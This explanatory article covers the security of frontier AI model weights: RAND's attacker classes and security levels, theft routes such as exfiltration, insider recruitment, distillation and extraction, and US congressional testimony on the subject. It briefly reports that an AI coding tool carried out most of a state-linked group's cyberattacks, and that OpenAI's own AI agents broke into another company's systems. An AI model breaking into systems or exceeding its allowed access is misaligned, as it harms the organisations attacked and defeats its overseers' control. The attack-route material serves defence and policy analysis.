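# Protecting frontier AI model weights: testimony to the US Congress, 2023–2025

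## What model weights are and how they can be stolen

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a program runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and repeatedly adjusts these numbers to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are stored in files, and anyone with a copy can run and alter the model. Between 2023 and 2025, three people from the industry told committees of the US Congress that thieves could steal the weights of frontier models (the most capable models at a given time), and that this was a national security matter. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and William Saunders, a former member of OpenAI's technical staff, testified to a Senate subcommittee. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, testified to House committees.

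In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the nonprofit research organisation RAND (2024) explained that weights appeal to thieves because they contain the results of everything a developer spends on computing power, data and a long run of algorithmic improvements. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both models of 2023. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments, so roughly 750 words). At that price, the money that trained GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. A thief avoids the training cost but still needs chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which he may be able to work out from the structure of the weights.

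The owner of stolen weights still has them, and so may not notice the theft. A developer can monitor what customers ask of its model and close the accounts of those who misuse it, but it can't do either with a stolen copy on someone else's computer, and it has no way to get that copy back. RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of a leading model leaking irreversibly, citing press reports about a Meta language model in March 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither case involved a foreign intelligence service breaking into an AI company, a possibility for which RAND argued mostly by analogy with attacks on other targets.

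### How long a copy takes

A model with one trillion parameters (used here to mean weights), stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it over a connection of 1 gigabit per second takes 16,000 seconds, or about 4.4 hours, so a thief could finish overnight. At 10 megabits per second, copying takes 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days, and defenders could notice the unauthorized transfer at any point in that time.

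This is the case for limiting outgoing traffic. RAND's second-highest security level calls for a much stricter limit, enforced in hardware (with low-bandwidth cables, for instance). RAND tentatively set the total that may leave in a year at 5 percent of the size of the weights. For the model above, that is 100 gigabytes a year, or an average of about 25 kilobits per second, so a full copy would take twenty years.

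But the model's answers to paying customers leave by the same route. If a token is about four bytes of text, 100 gigabytes is 25 billion tokens, which gives a million customers about fifty words a day each. A developer could run several protected stores, as RAND allowed, but each would hold another copy of the weights to guard. RAND's interviewees disagreed about this measure. Some thought it extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought it would fail to stop thieves and badly hurt legitimate use. Limiting the connection's speed also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a portable drive, so the same grade bans laptops, phones and USB sticks from the area around the weights.

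### Four ways to get a model's abilities

To steal the weights, an outsider has to copy them out of the developer's systems without permission, which is called exfiltration. This usually takes a chain of small failures. One of RAND's examples is the breach of the password manager LastPass. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a patch had been available for more than two years. They then captured the employee's password as it was typed and used it to reach sensitive company material. Access controls, the technical rules for which people and programs may reach a file, don't help much against someone who logs in with an authorised person's account. They help even less if there is a second copy somewhere the rules don't cover. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers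 at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. Keeping weights on personal laptops is not allowed even at RAND's second-lowest security grade.

An insider is already past most of these defences. The insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access steals, leaks or damages what they can reach. RAND's experts broadly agreed that it was a significant source of risk, one of the few subjects on which they did agree. Recruiting an insider is easier than people assume, because the recruiter can lie about who he is. He can tell a story about transparency to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or about slowing AI down to one who thinks it is moving too fast.

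The main remedies for insider theft are to let fewer people near the weights and to make sure that nobody acts alone. RAND's middle grade allows 20 people to copy weights, 50 to access them directly on an isolated network, and 100 to have more restricted access that limits what they can take out. It also includes a form of two-party control, the rule that nobody reaches a critical system without a second person's approval, by requiring at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code. Some of the experts said that weights could not be secure unless the number of people with access was cut to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Saunders's warning to the Senate concerned insider theft.

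Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, which leaves nothing to steal. RAND excluded these open-weight models from its analysis because guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can get another. They still matter a great deal for competition between countries. In October 2026, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that China had embraced open-weight models, and that researchers saw this as closing the gap in AI capability with the United States.

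Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, which copies abilities without copying weights. The distiller sends a large number of questions through the ordinary customer interface and uses the answers as training data. Limiting traffic out of the weight store does little to prevent this, because the answers are the product being sold. A developer can look for customers with odd patterns of questions and cut them off. RAND listed distillation among its routes of attack, along with model extraction, in which the attacker tries to calculate the weights themselves from the model's answers. Researchers had already used extraction to recover one component of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about how hard extraction is, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

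A rival's sudden improvement is therefore poor evidence of theft. In the RAND follow-up *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) noted that the V3 and R1 models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, competed with leading American models on several benchmarks despite about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They credited this at least in part to algorithmic innovations, "including distillation from reasoning models", but did not say whose models those were. Such innovations do not require stolen weights. They also cautioned that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million covered only the final training run; analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

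### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND based its 2024 report on interviews with 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and on published accounts of real attacks. It listed 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories, ranging from exploiting unpatched software and guessing passwords to bribery, tampering with suppliers and military seizure of a data centre. RAND found real examples of most of them, though few involved AI companies. The experts then scored how feasible each method was for each of five classes of attacker. Eight methods were rated probably infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two stronger ones, so a company that plans only for criminals may overlook them.

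RAND set out five cumulative security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each is defined by the strongest class of attacker that a developer at that level could probably keep out. For each level, RAND also set a benchmark, which lists the security measures it estimated to be the minimum.

| Level | Attacker | Resources for one operation | Some measures in the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login, access logs |
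| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights on servers only, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Insider-threat programme, few people able to copy weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on output, isolated storage |
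| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Fully disconnected network for weights not in production use |

Systems at the first four levels can "likely thwart" their attackers, but for SL5 RAND required only that a claim to thwart most operations at that level be plausible. The gap between SL4 and SL5 is also larger than a single step suggests. RAND estimated that the top cyber-capable nations can each mount more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, while SL5 concerns the handful they care about most.

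The experts largely agreed on the measures for SL1 and SL2 but disagreed fundamentally about the higher levels. One view was that the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, and another was that no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. "SL4" therefore describes an attacker fairly precisely, but it is a much less precise guide to whether a given set of defences would hold. RAND said that the benchmarks were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A strong score in one area, such as encryption, also doesn't make up for a weakness in another, such as an engineer who can be bribed.

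Some of the 2024 report is now out of date, including its cost figures and its judgement that certain protections built into AI chips were not ready for production, but its definitions are still used. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker classes and the five levels, renamed the levels WSL1 to WSL5 (the W is for weights), and added a parallel scale for algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind a model. They found 44 routes by which such know-how can leak, six of them new. They argued that a stolen weight file gives its holder a working model at once, while a stolen training method can improve every model its holder builds afterwards, provided the holder has the chips and engineers to use it. Know-how is also much harder to protect, because some of it can be passed on in a short conversation.

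Most of the other follow-up work has focused on the top level, SL5. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet achievable and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by the RAND report's lead author, Nevo, has since proposed a national effort to reach it, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a project to write the standard. The first version, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), was published in May 2026 and sets out requirements for AI data centres, with attention to keeping researchers productive. It gives developers a concrete target but is not evidence that any of them has met it.

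### How congressional testimony works

A Senate or House committee invites witnesses to a hearing, and each files a written statement, usually longer than the spoken version. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) is a typical example. At the hearing, each witness gives a short oral statement, under oath if the committee requires it, and members take turns asking questions. Members can send more questions in writing afterwards. On 10 September, eleven weeks after his hearing, Clark (2025) replied in *Questions for the Record* to Representative Seth Moulton about norms for military AI.

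These pieces are often kept in different places. The printed record of another AI hearing, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025), refers readers to a separate website for the written statements and says the follow-up questions "may be available upon request". Anyone who checks only a transcript can wrongly conclude that a witness never said something.

Testimony is good evidence of what a witness was willing to tell Congress, and when. It is also evidence of what the witness saw firsthand, such as conditions at a former employer, though these accounts go out of date as the company changes. Forecasts and policy advice are opinion, even under oath. Committees choose their witnesses and rarely check technical claims independently, and company executives have a commercial interest in the rules under discussion. A hearing doesn't itself change the law. If Congress later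 passes something similar to a witness's proposal, the similarity alone doesn't show that the testimony caused it, since legislators will normally have heard the same proposal elsewhere.

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) is a lightly edited record of Amodei's Senate hearing, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) includes Saunders's written statement for the other Senate hearing. Clark first appeared at a joint hearing of two subcommittees, according to the House Science Committee's *Federal Science Agencies and the Promise of AI in Driving Scientific Discoveries* (2024), although he addressed his *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (2024) to the full committee. His second appearance was before the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and the official transcript is the committee's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

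| Date | Chamber | Committee | Witness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2023 | Senate | Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | Dario Amodei |
| 6 February 2024 | House | Science, Space, and Technology, Research and Technology Subcommittee and Energy Subcommittee | Jack Clark |
| 17 September 2024 | Senate | Judiciary, Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law | William Saunders |
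| 25 June 2025 | House | Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party | Jack Clark |

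## The argument that theft is a form of export

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D.*, Amodei (2023) approached the security of model weights through biology. He first argued that AI was improving quickly and predictably. Developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, chip speeds were doubling every one to two years, and training algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. He treated the product of the three as a rough measure of an AI system's power, which by his figures was growing six- to twentyfold a year. He therefore asked senators to make policy for the systems of 2025 and 2026 rather than those of 2023.

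Some steps in making a biological weapon can't be learned from Google or a textbook, and Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether AI could help with them. Models of the time could fill in some of these steps, though "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei warned that without safeguards, models might fill in all of them within two to three years, allowing far more people to carry out a large-scale attack.

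Anthropic had trained its models to refuse such requests and built systems to catch users who tried anyway. But someone could get around these safeguards by building a model from scratch, stealing one from a company's servers or adapting one that a developer had published. Amodei's first recommendation was therefore to secure the whole supply chain, from chipmaking machines to chips to trained models. He wrote that the models were "vulnerable to 'export' through cybertheft or uncontrolled release" and that their developers should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.

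The comparison with exports is the strongest part of the argument, and it holds even if the forecast about biology is wrong. Export controls are legal limits on sending goods, software or technology to foreign countries or persons. The United States restricts chip exports to China largely because of the models that China could train with the chips. Someone who copies a finished model gets it directly, without a shipment that customs officers could stop. But export controls restrict what an owner sends, so they don't stop a thief who takes the model without permission. To prevent theft, a government has to make the owner defend the model, which is what Amodei asked for.

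The biological premise is harder to assess. Amodei described the study only in outline and offered senators the details in private, so no one can check it from the public record. Later figures from Clark show rapid movement in the direction Amodei predicted. On a set of tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, an Anthropic model released in February 2025 scored about 50 out of 100, and its successor in May scored over 80, though a high score doesn't show that someone could use the model to produce a working weapon.

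### What Anthropic proposed the same day

Amodei did not tell the senators what strict standards would contain, but Anthropic described them in *Frontier Model Security* (2023), posted on the day of the hearing. Its main proposal was two-party control over every system used to develop, train, host or run a frontier model. No employee would have standing access. Anyone who needed access would ask a colleague, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. This is broader than the version in RAND's middle security level, which requires a second person's approval only for changes to sensitive code. Anthropic's version would make it hard for one employee to steal weights alone, but two could still do it together, as could one whose colleague approves requests without reading them.

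Anthropic also wanted developers to adopt two existing standards for secure software, one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other called Supply Chain Levels for Software Artifacts, which covers how programs are built and distributed. Together they create a chain of custody that lets people trace a model in use back to the company that made it. Secure coding leaves fewer flaws for an intruder to exploit, but the chain of custody does little to prevent copying, since a thief has no reason to keep the records.

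Anthropic suggested that enforcement start with government purchasing. A 2021 executive order had led to security conditions for federal software contracts, and software companies had invested heavily to keep those contracts. Many AI developers train and run their models on computers rented from large cloud companies, which also sell to the government. Conditions on the cloud companies would reach most of the industry without a new law, and binding rules could follow. Anthropic also wanted the government to treat advanced AI much as it treats critical infrastructure such as financial services, so that companies and agencies would share information about attackers.

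Anthropic, Amodei's company, wrote that it was still putting in place the measures he was asking Congress to require.

### The exchange with Senator Hawley

In his spoken statement, Amodei reduced model security to a few words at the end of a sentence about the supply chain and left out the call for mandatory standards. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the point then received little attention.

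Josh Hawley of Missouri, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked about the supply chain in his second round of questions. He took it to mean chips and asked where most of them were made. Amodei answered that the chain also included finished systems, which "could be stolen or released in an uncontrolled way". Hawley repeated his question, and Amodei named the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. When Hawley asked about restricting or banning components made in China, Amodei said he knew little about that and suggested thinking "in the other direction", about whether American products ended up in the wrong places. He mentioned Anthropic's post and described a state, a criminal or a rogue organisation stealing a model that had cost millions of dollars to train. Hawley then asked what a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production.

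The two men used the same phrase for different problems. Hawley was worried about what the United States had to buy from abroad, and Amodei about what might leave the country. When Hawley later called Amodei's point about supply chains "absolutely critical", he was arguing for decoupling from China. Amodei went along with the change of subject, saying that moving chip factories to the United States might take five to seven years, while he expected dangerous AI capabilities in two or three. No senator asked how Anthropic guarded its own weights. The subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, came closest when he mentioned the leak of Meta's LLaMA model, but his question was about open-weight models.

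Accounts of the hearing varied in the same way. Senator Josh Hawley's office, in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), listed his topics as including supply chains, the movement of jobs overseas, and large technology companies' role in smaller AI firms. Fox News described Amodei's first recommendation as a limit on equipment exports. BNN Bloomberg (2023) did include the models in its description of the supply chain.

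Near the end, Hawley asked each witness for one or two things that Congress should do immediately. Amodei chose testing and auditing, which he described as scaffolding for dealing with many risks, and urged Congress to have rules in place by 2025 or 2026. He did not mention theft or the security standards he also wanted. There is a reasonable case for putting testing first, since without it nobody knows which models are dangerous enough to justify expensive protection. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio named cybersecurity as one of the areas where he wanted heavy investment in safety.

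Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the subcommittee that Americans had "slightly overstated" the current threat from China, whose main AI institutions he had visited a month earlier. He said Chinese developers had mostly built copies of American systems, and the copies were not nearly as good. He added that China intended to lead the world and was probably spending more public money than the United States. Russell's account of what Chinese developers could build is little evidence of what Chinese spies could steal, and a country that is behind has more to gain from a stolen model. His assessment was also soon out of date. Clark told the House China committee in September 2025 that DeepSeek's R1 had temporarily cut the American lead from 18 months to six.

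### Chips come first, 2024–2025

Clark's written statement to the House Science Committee in February 2024 was about the National AI Research Resource, a public pool of computing power for researchers. He did not mention weight theft, but his cost figures show how much a thief could save. He put the cost of training a frontier model at $1 million to $5 million in 2020 and $50 million to $100 million in 2022 and 2023, and thought it could reach $1 billion towards the end of 2025.

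At a hearing on 8 May 2025, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, attacked the Biden administration's export rule on "chips and model weights" because he thought it would have crippled American companies' sales abroad. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that OpenAI had given another organisation a copy of its weights only in its partnership with the US National Laboratories. Both men were talking about copies that a company chooses to send. Altman did not mention theft of weights in his prepared statement, and none of the first fourteen senators to question the witnesses asked about it.

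In his written statement to the House China committee seven weeks later, Clark recommended stronger chip controls, federal testing of AI models and faster government use of AI. He did ask for action on weights, but only in an addendum, where he called for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights" without saying which weights or what would be appropriate. Amodei had proposed a different remedy in 2023. An export restriction would stop a company from sending its weights to a forbidden customer, but it would do nothing about a thief unless it also set security conditions.

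Representative Haley Stevens of Michigan described Clark in a written question as favouring controls on both chips and weights, and asked which loopholes were most urgent. Clark discussed Nvidia's H20 chip, smuggling through third countries and the budget of the agency that enforces export controls, but did not mention weights.

Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, was more explicit about priorities when he testified to a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee on 2 December 2025. In his *Statement for the Record* (Chhabra, 2025), he called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. He wrote that American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that manufacturers were probably making around a hundred times as many. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from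 using American chips and models remotely, and proposed voluntary standards for trustworthy AI among allies, but he made no recommendation on weight theft.

If the main worry is competition with China, this order makes sense. A state that steals a model still needs many chips to serve it to millions of users or to train a successor, so chip controls also limit what it gains from the theft. They help much less against the attack Amodei described in 2023, because a small group seeking laboratory advice from a stolen model could run it on a few servers.

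One of Chhabra's examples supports the earlier argument. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming tool Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. The AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. Chhabra used the case to argue for better AI in cyber defence. But Anthropic could spot the attackers and cut them off only because they were using its service rather than a stolen copy of the model.

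### Published models

The obvious objection to spending heavily on security is that some companies publish their models' weights. At the 2023 hearing, Bengio said anyone could take one of these open-weight models and cheaply adapt it to a harmful purpose without paying the roughly $100 million it cost to train. As an immediate remedy, he proposed that the government stop companies from releasing more of the largest models.

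Amodei largely agreed, but he thought that the models published so far carried fairly limited risks and that smaller ones might do more good than harm. He worried about where the largest were heading. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, he warned that a company loses control of a model once it is released. The same is true after a theft, and his written statement had grouped theft with uncontrolled release.

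How much the objection matters depends on how far the best published model is behind the best guarded one. Clark estimated in the 2025 statement that both versions of R1, which DeepSeek published for anyone to download, were about six months behind the American frontier when they came out. On the pathogen tests, the newer version scored about 22 out of 100, against more than 80 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. But on the hardest questions in one test about biological weapons, R1 beat Anthropic's newest models. Anthropic ran all these tests itself. If the results are roughly right, a stolen frontier model in mid-2025 would have given the thief a real advantage, but perhaps only for half a year in many areas. The case for strict protection is therefore strongest for the newest models and weakens as published ones catch up.

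Amodei returned to the subject in July 2026, after reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. On Anthropic's website, he opposed such a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He repeated that nobody can withdraw weights after release, and he wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. He sounded more relaxed about open models than he had in 2023, but the practical difference may be smaller. He had already asked for tests before release then, and a developer whose model failed a mandatory test presumably couldn't publish it.

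### Distillation

Distillation bypasses weight security. Helen Toner, interim executive director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former OpenAI board member, discussed this in her April 2026 *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She cited Anthropic's report that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges with its models. That averages under 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed.

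Toner replied that distillation can't copy a whole model. It mainly supplies training data, and a rival still needs chips, algorithms and skilled staff. She wrote that experts broadly regard weights as the most important intellectual property for a frontier company to protect, because stolen weights are already a finished model. She thought it was unclear from public evidence how much distillation had helped Chinese developers, and unlikely that it was the main reason for their progress.

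In his July 2026 post, Amodei considered distillation more effective. He thought it could bring China's best models to within a few months of America's, though not level with them. If he is right, distillation already gives a rival state much of what it would gain by stealing a model, so weight security matters less against that rival. It still matters, because the last few months of progress may include the most important capabilities.

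Toner warned against focusing only on distillation. Measures against it could hinder ordinary customers or take staff away from detecting Chinese use of AI for cyberattacks. She wanted Congress to press AI companies on cybersecurity and to consider removing legal obstacles to vetting and monitoring staff with access to sensitive material.

However, none of her examples of actual theft involved weights. An attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and took information about how it develops its technology. In January 2026 a court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking confidential material, much of it about AI chips. In the weeks before the hearing, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to AI companies. These cases show that AI companies are targets and that some thieves succeed, but not how often thieves steal weights.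 The reason for putting weights first is how much damage their theft would do.

### The companies' own interests

Anthropic could profit from much of what its witnesses requested. Chip controls hold back its Chinese competitors, security standards are easier for a large company to afford than for a small one, and closer cooperation with the government would help Anthropic protect its most valuable property. Hawley was already suspicious of the industry in 2023. Before turning to supply chains, he questioned Amodei about Google's stake in Anthropic, which the press had reported as $300 million for at least 10 percent, and he called control of AI by a handful of companies and governments "a huge, huge problem".

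Some of the requests would also cost Anthropic money, since mandatory standards would bind it too and two-party control slows down its staff. Anthropic argued that even young companies without large resources could manage two-party control, which partly answers the worry about small competitors. It didn't say what the full set of measures would cost these companies.

Chhabra gave a more concrete example of sacrifice. In September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies with majority owners based in China or other restricted regions, wherever the companies operated. Chhabra described this as putting national security ahead of "our near-term profit interest". In the longer run, though, keeping Chinese companies from building products on Claude could also help Anthropic. Amodei wrote in July 2026 that protecting American companies from competition "has never been my goal", but outsiders can't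 check his motives.

Support from people who don't sell AI models is better evidence. Toner, who works at a university, also puts weights first, and RAND devoted a long report to them. Neither is completely independent of the industry, since Toner once sat on OpenAI's board and RAND interviewed people from AI companies. But neither would gain customers if Congress adopted security standards.

Toner also objected to companies using intellectual property protection as an excuse for secrecy. She argued that they could disclose the results of safety tests, their reasons for thinking a model safe and how much of their research AI was doing, without revealing much about how to build the model. They could share the most sensitive results with the government alone. Anthropic's treatment of its 2023 biology study roughly fits that advice. Amodei announced the conclusion in public, briefed officials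 and offered senators the details in private.

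## The warning about insiders at OpenAI

William Saunders testified to the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, when he no longer worked for an AI company. He had resigned from OpenAI that February after three years there on a team that studied how people could understand and control AI systems. He and three other witnesses testified under oath: Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member; Margaret Mitchell, formerly of Google; and David Evan Harris, formerly of Meta.

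Saunders (2024) told the senators in his written testimony that advanced AI would be a valuable target for foreign adversaries and that OpenAI had not prioritized internal security. He wrote that for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have let him "or hundreds of other engineers at the company" bypass access controls and steal OpenAI's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

Saunders claimed that hundreds of people could have taken the models over a long period, but he did not say that anyone had. He also did not describe the vulnerabilities, say how long they lasted, or say whether OpenAI had since fixed them. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so his claim about that model can only cover his last year or two at the company.

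The hundreds of people Saunders described far exceed the 20 who are allowed to copy weights at RAND's middle security level. The figures are only loosely comparable, though, because RAND counted people with permission, while Saunders counted people who could have copied the weights without it.

Hendrix's transcript of the spoken testimony has "hundreds of other employees". That group is wider than the one in the written testimony, since it could include lawyers and sales staff who wouldn't know how to exploit a software flaw. TechTarget's *Former OpenAI associates fear AGI, lack of U.S. AI policy* also reported "employees" but left out the number. The written version is safer to quote because Saunders prepared it in advance and it claims less.

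He presumably knew first-hand that he could have reached the models, but he probably inferred the figure for everyone else from how many colleagues had similar user accounts. He worked on AI alignment rather than security, so he may not have known what alarms a thief would have set off.

### How hundreds of people come within reach of the weights

Researchers who study a model retrain copies of it and examine the numbers inside, so their programs have to read the weights. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), published four months after Saunders left, described the resulting conflict between protecting the weights from exfiltration and giving researchers enough access to be productive.

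Staff tend to accumulate permissions they don't need, because giving a whole team one broad set is quicker than working out what each person needs, and people who change projects rarely ask to lose their old access. OpenAI wrote that it had started using GPT-4 to suggest narrower permissions to staff, to reduce dependence on "broad, generic, and over-permissive roles". This suggests that OpenAI probably had such roles.

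A single flaw can then expose the weights to everyone at once. On a shared research computer, hundreds of people may send their experiments to the same scheduling program, which needs permission to read many files. If a flaw lets users run commands as that program, each of them gains all of its permissions. Saunders did not say that this happened at OpenAI, but such a flaw would fit his description of access controls that hundreds of people could get around.

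### What the usual controls would have stopped

Two-party control protects against an engineer who asks for the weights under a pretext and against an outsider with one stolen password. It does much less if a flaw lets the engineer reach the files without asking anyone, though a second reviewer might still have caught the flaw when someone wrote the code. By June 2024 OpenAI required approval from more than one person both for access to stored weights and for changes to its infrastructure code. These requirements slow work because engineers have to wait for a colleague's approval.

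Time-limited access reduces the number of accounts worth stealing. Suppose 300 researchers each need the weights on two of the twenty working days in a month. If their access is permanent, a thief can use any of the 300 accounts on any day, but if it expires after each use, only about 30 are open at a time. Time limits wouldn't help against a flaw that opens the files to everyone. People would also have to keep renewing their access, and a long experiment may fail when a permission runs out overnight.

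Limits on outgoing traffic apply to everyone, whatever their access permissions. An engineer who gets past every access rule still has to move terabytes of data out, so this control would probably have done the most to address the gap Saunders described. In 2024, OpenAI blocked all outgoing traffic except to a list of approved internet destinations. A list won't stop a thief who has his own account at an approved destination, but a cap on transfer speed would slow him down. The list also delays researchers, who have to wait for approval whenever they need data or software from a new source.

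Saunders thought OpenAI's security was weak because the company wanted to avoid this kind of delay. He told the subcommittee that one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity", and that it was reluctant to adopt safer systems if they made extra work for researchers or slowed them down.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) later gave some idea of the expense and delay that tighter security can cause. It described how the company tightened its research systems after its own AI agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026. The work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI had paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks, and in mid-August a significant number of other research jobs were still waiting to move to the new systems. These measures were meant mainly to contain the models, so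 protecting against insiders alone would presumably cause less expense and delay.

### The senators' questions

None of the seven senators who asked questions raised the theft of models. John Kennedy asked how licensing and the labelling of AI content would work, Amy Klobuchar asked about journalism and faked election material, and Marsha Blackburn asked about Meta's use of personal data. Hawley pressed Toner on whether OpenAI's Sam Altman had accurately described the company's safety testing to the same subcommittee in 2023. She said the testing could be described that way, but that the question was how much testing was enough and who decided.

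Saunders answered questions only from the chairman, Richard Blumenthal, who came closest to the subject without intending to. Blumenthal read out a message from Jan Leike, who had led Saunders's team and had recently left OpenAI, listing security among the areas that deserved more of the company's effort. He asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders replied that OpenAI would first have to "nail security", so that nobody could steal a dangerous system before the company had worked out what it could do. Blumenthal then invited the other witnesses to comment and did not return to the point.

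Near the end, Blumenthal asked whether regulation would put American companies at a disadvantage to foreign ones, and Saunders brought up theft again. He said that if a foreign government stole an advanced system before anyone understood its dangers, the two countries could end up in a standoff, each afraid of how the other would use it. He didn't think a country could "have a lead without being really careful about security".

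Toner had already told Hawley that people used competition with China as "an all-purpose excuse to not regulate". Her reasons, given in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (Toner, 2024), were that China was already regulating its own AI companies, its economy was in difficulty, and it was far from ready to overtake the United States. She also argued that well-aimed rules need not slow innovation, and gave the senators the example of credit cards, where banks invented better security after they became responsible for the cost of fraud.

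Her view of China's position looked less certain four months later, when DeepSeek released R1. Saunders's argument doesn't depend on China being weak. If American companies are ahead, a rival gains more by stealing from them, so anyone who wants to protect the lead has a reason to support security rules.

Hawley had opened by saying he valued these witnesses because executives who had come before the subcommittee "always seem to have a very significant financial interest in what they're saying", while former insiders had less reason to give a flattering account. This is a fair point in Saunders's favour, since admitting weak security embarrasses a company and he no longer had to protect OpenAI's reputation. But people who resign in protest also want others to see that they were right. Saunders had left because he no longer trusted OpenAI to make responsible decisions about advanced AI, and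 a story of careless security supported his choice to leave.

### What Saunders asked Congress to do

Saunders wanted legal protection for whistleblowers and a clear place in government for them to go. He wanted outside testing of AI models before and after release, with the results shared. He also supported an independent oversight body and compulsory transparency, both part of a framework that Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed. He did not ask for any specific rule on model weights.

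The whistleblower proposal is most closely connected to his security claim. He said that when he resigned, OpenAI gave departing staff an agreement not to criticise the company, and those who refused to sign would lose their shares in it. They were also not allowed to reveal that the agreement existed. We can therefore infer little about whether he was right from the silence of other former employees.

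Existing whistleblower laws might not have helped them either. Saunders attached to his statement a letter that he and other current and former employees of AI companies had signed. They complained that the usual protections cover illegal conduct, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Weak protection of weights is a good example of such a risk. They asked for an anonymous way to reach company boards, regulators and an independent expert body. A private channel is especially useful for reporting security flaws, because describing an unfixed flaw in public also alerts thieves.

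His other proposals would have done less. Testing a model for dangerous abilities can show how much protection it needs, but not who is able to copy it. The audits Toner proposed could have found that out. She wanted Congress to require audits for some AI systems, and she wanted a federal authority to license the auditors. She pointed out that a company can show confidential material to an auditor without publishing it.

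Amodei had asked the same subcommittee for mandatory cybersecurity standards a year earlier. Saunders had better evidence that such standards were needed, but he didn't explicitly present it as an argument for them.

### Other evidence about OpenAI's security

OpenAI appears not to have answered Saunders's claim directly. Four months before the hearing, Altman and OpenAI's president, Brockman, had promised "world-class security" in reply to Leike, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.

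The June 2024 description of OpenAI's research systems is more useful. It includes the three controls discussed above, along with attacks staged by the company's own testers and an outside security firm. But OpenAI did not say when it introduced each control, so it may have added some after Saunders left. It wrote that its protections for weights "may include" the measures it listed, and that research sometimes required exceptions to its rules. It also withheld details of how it detects theft. The two accounts can both be true, since OpenAI described its controls and Saunders described people getting around them.

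A hacker had also stolen information from OpenAI's internal messaging in 2023, a theft that Toner later cited to Congress. The information came from a staff discussion forum, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times report republished by The Star. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 but did not inform the public or the FBI. They believed that the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and no customer data had been stolen. Fortune (2024) carried the same story but took it from the Times, so it isn't separate confirmation.

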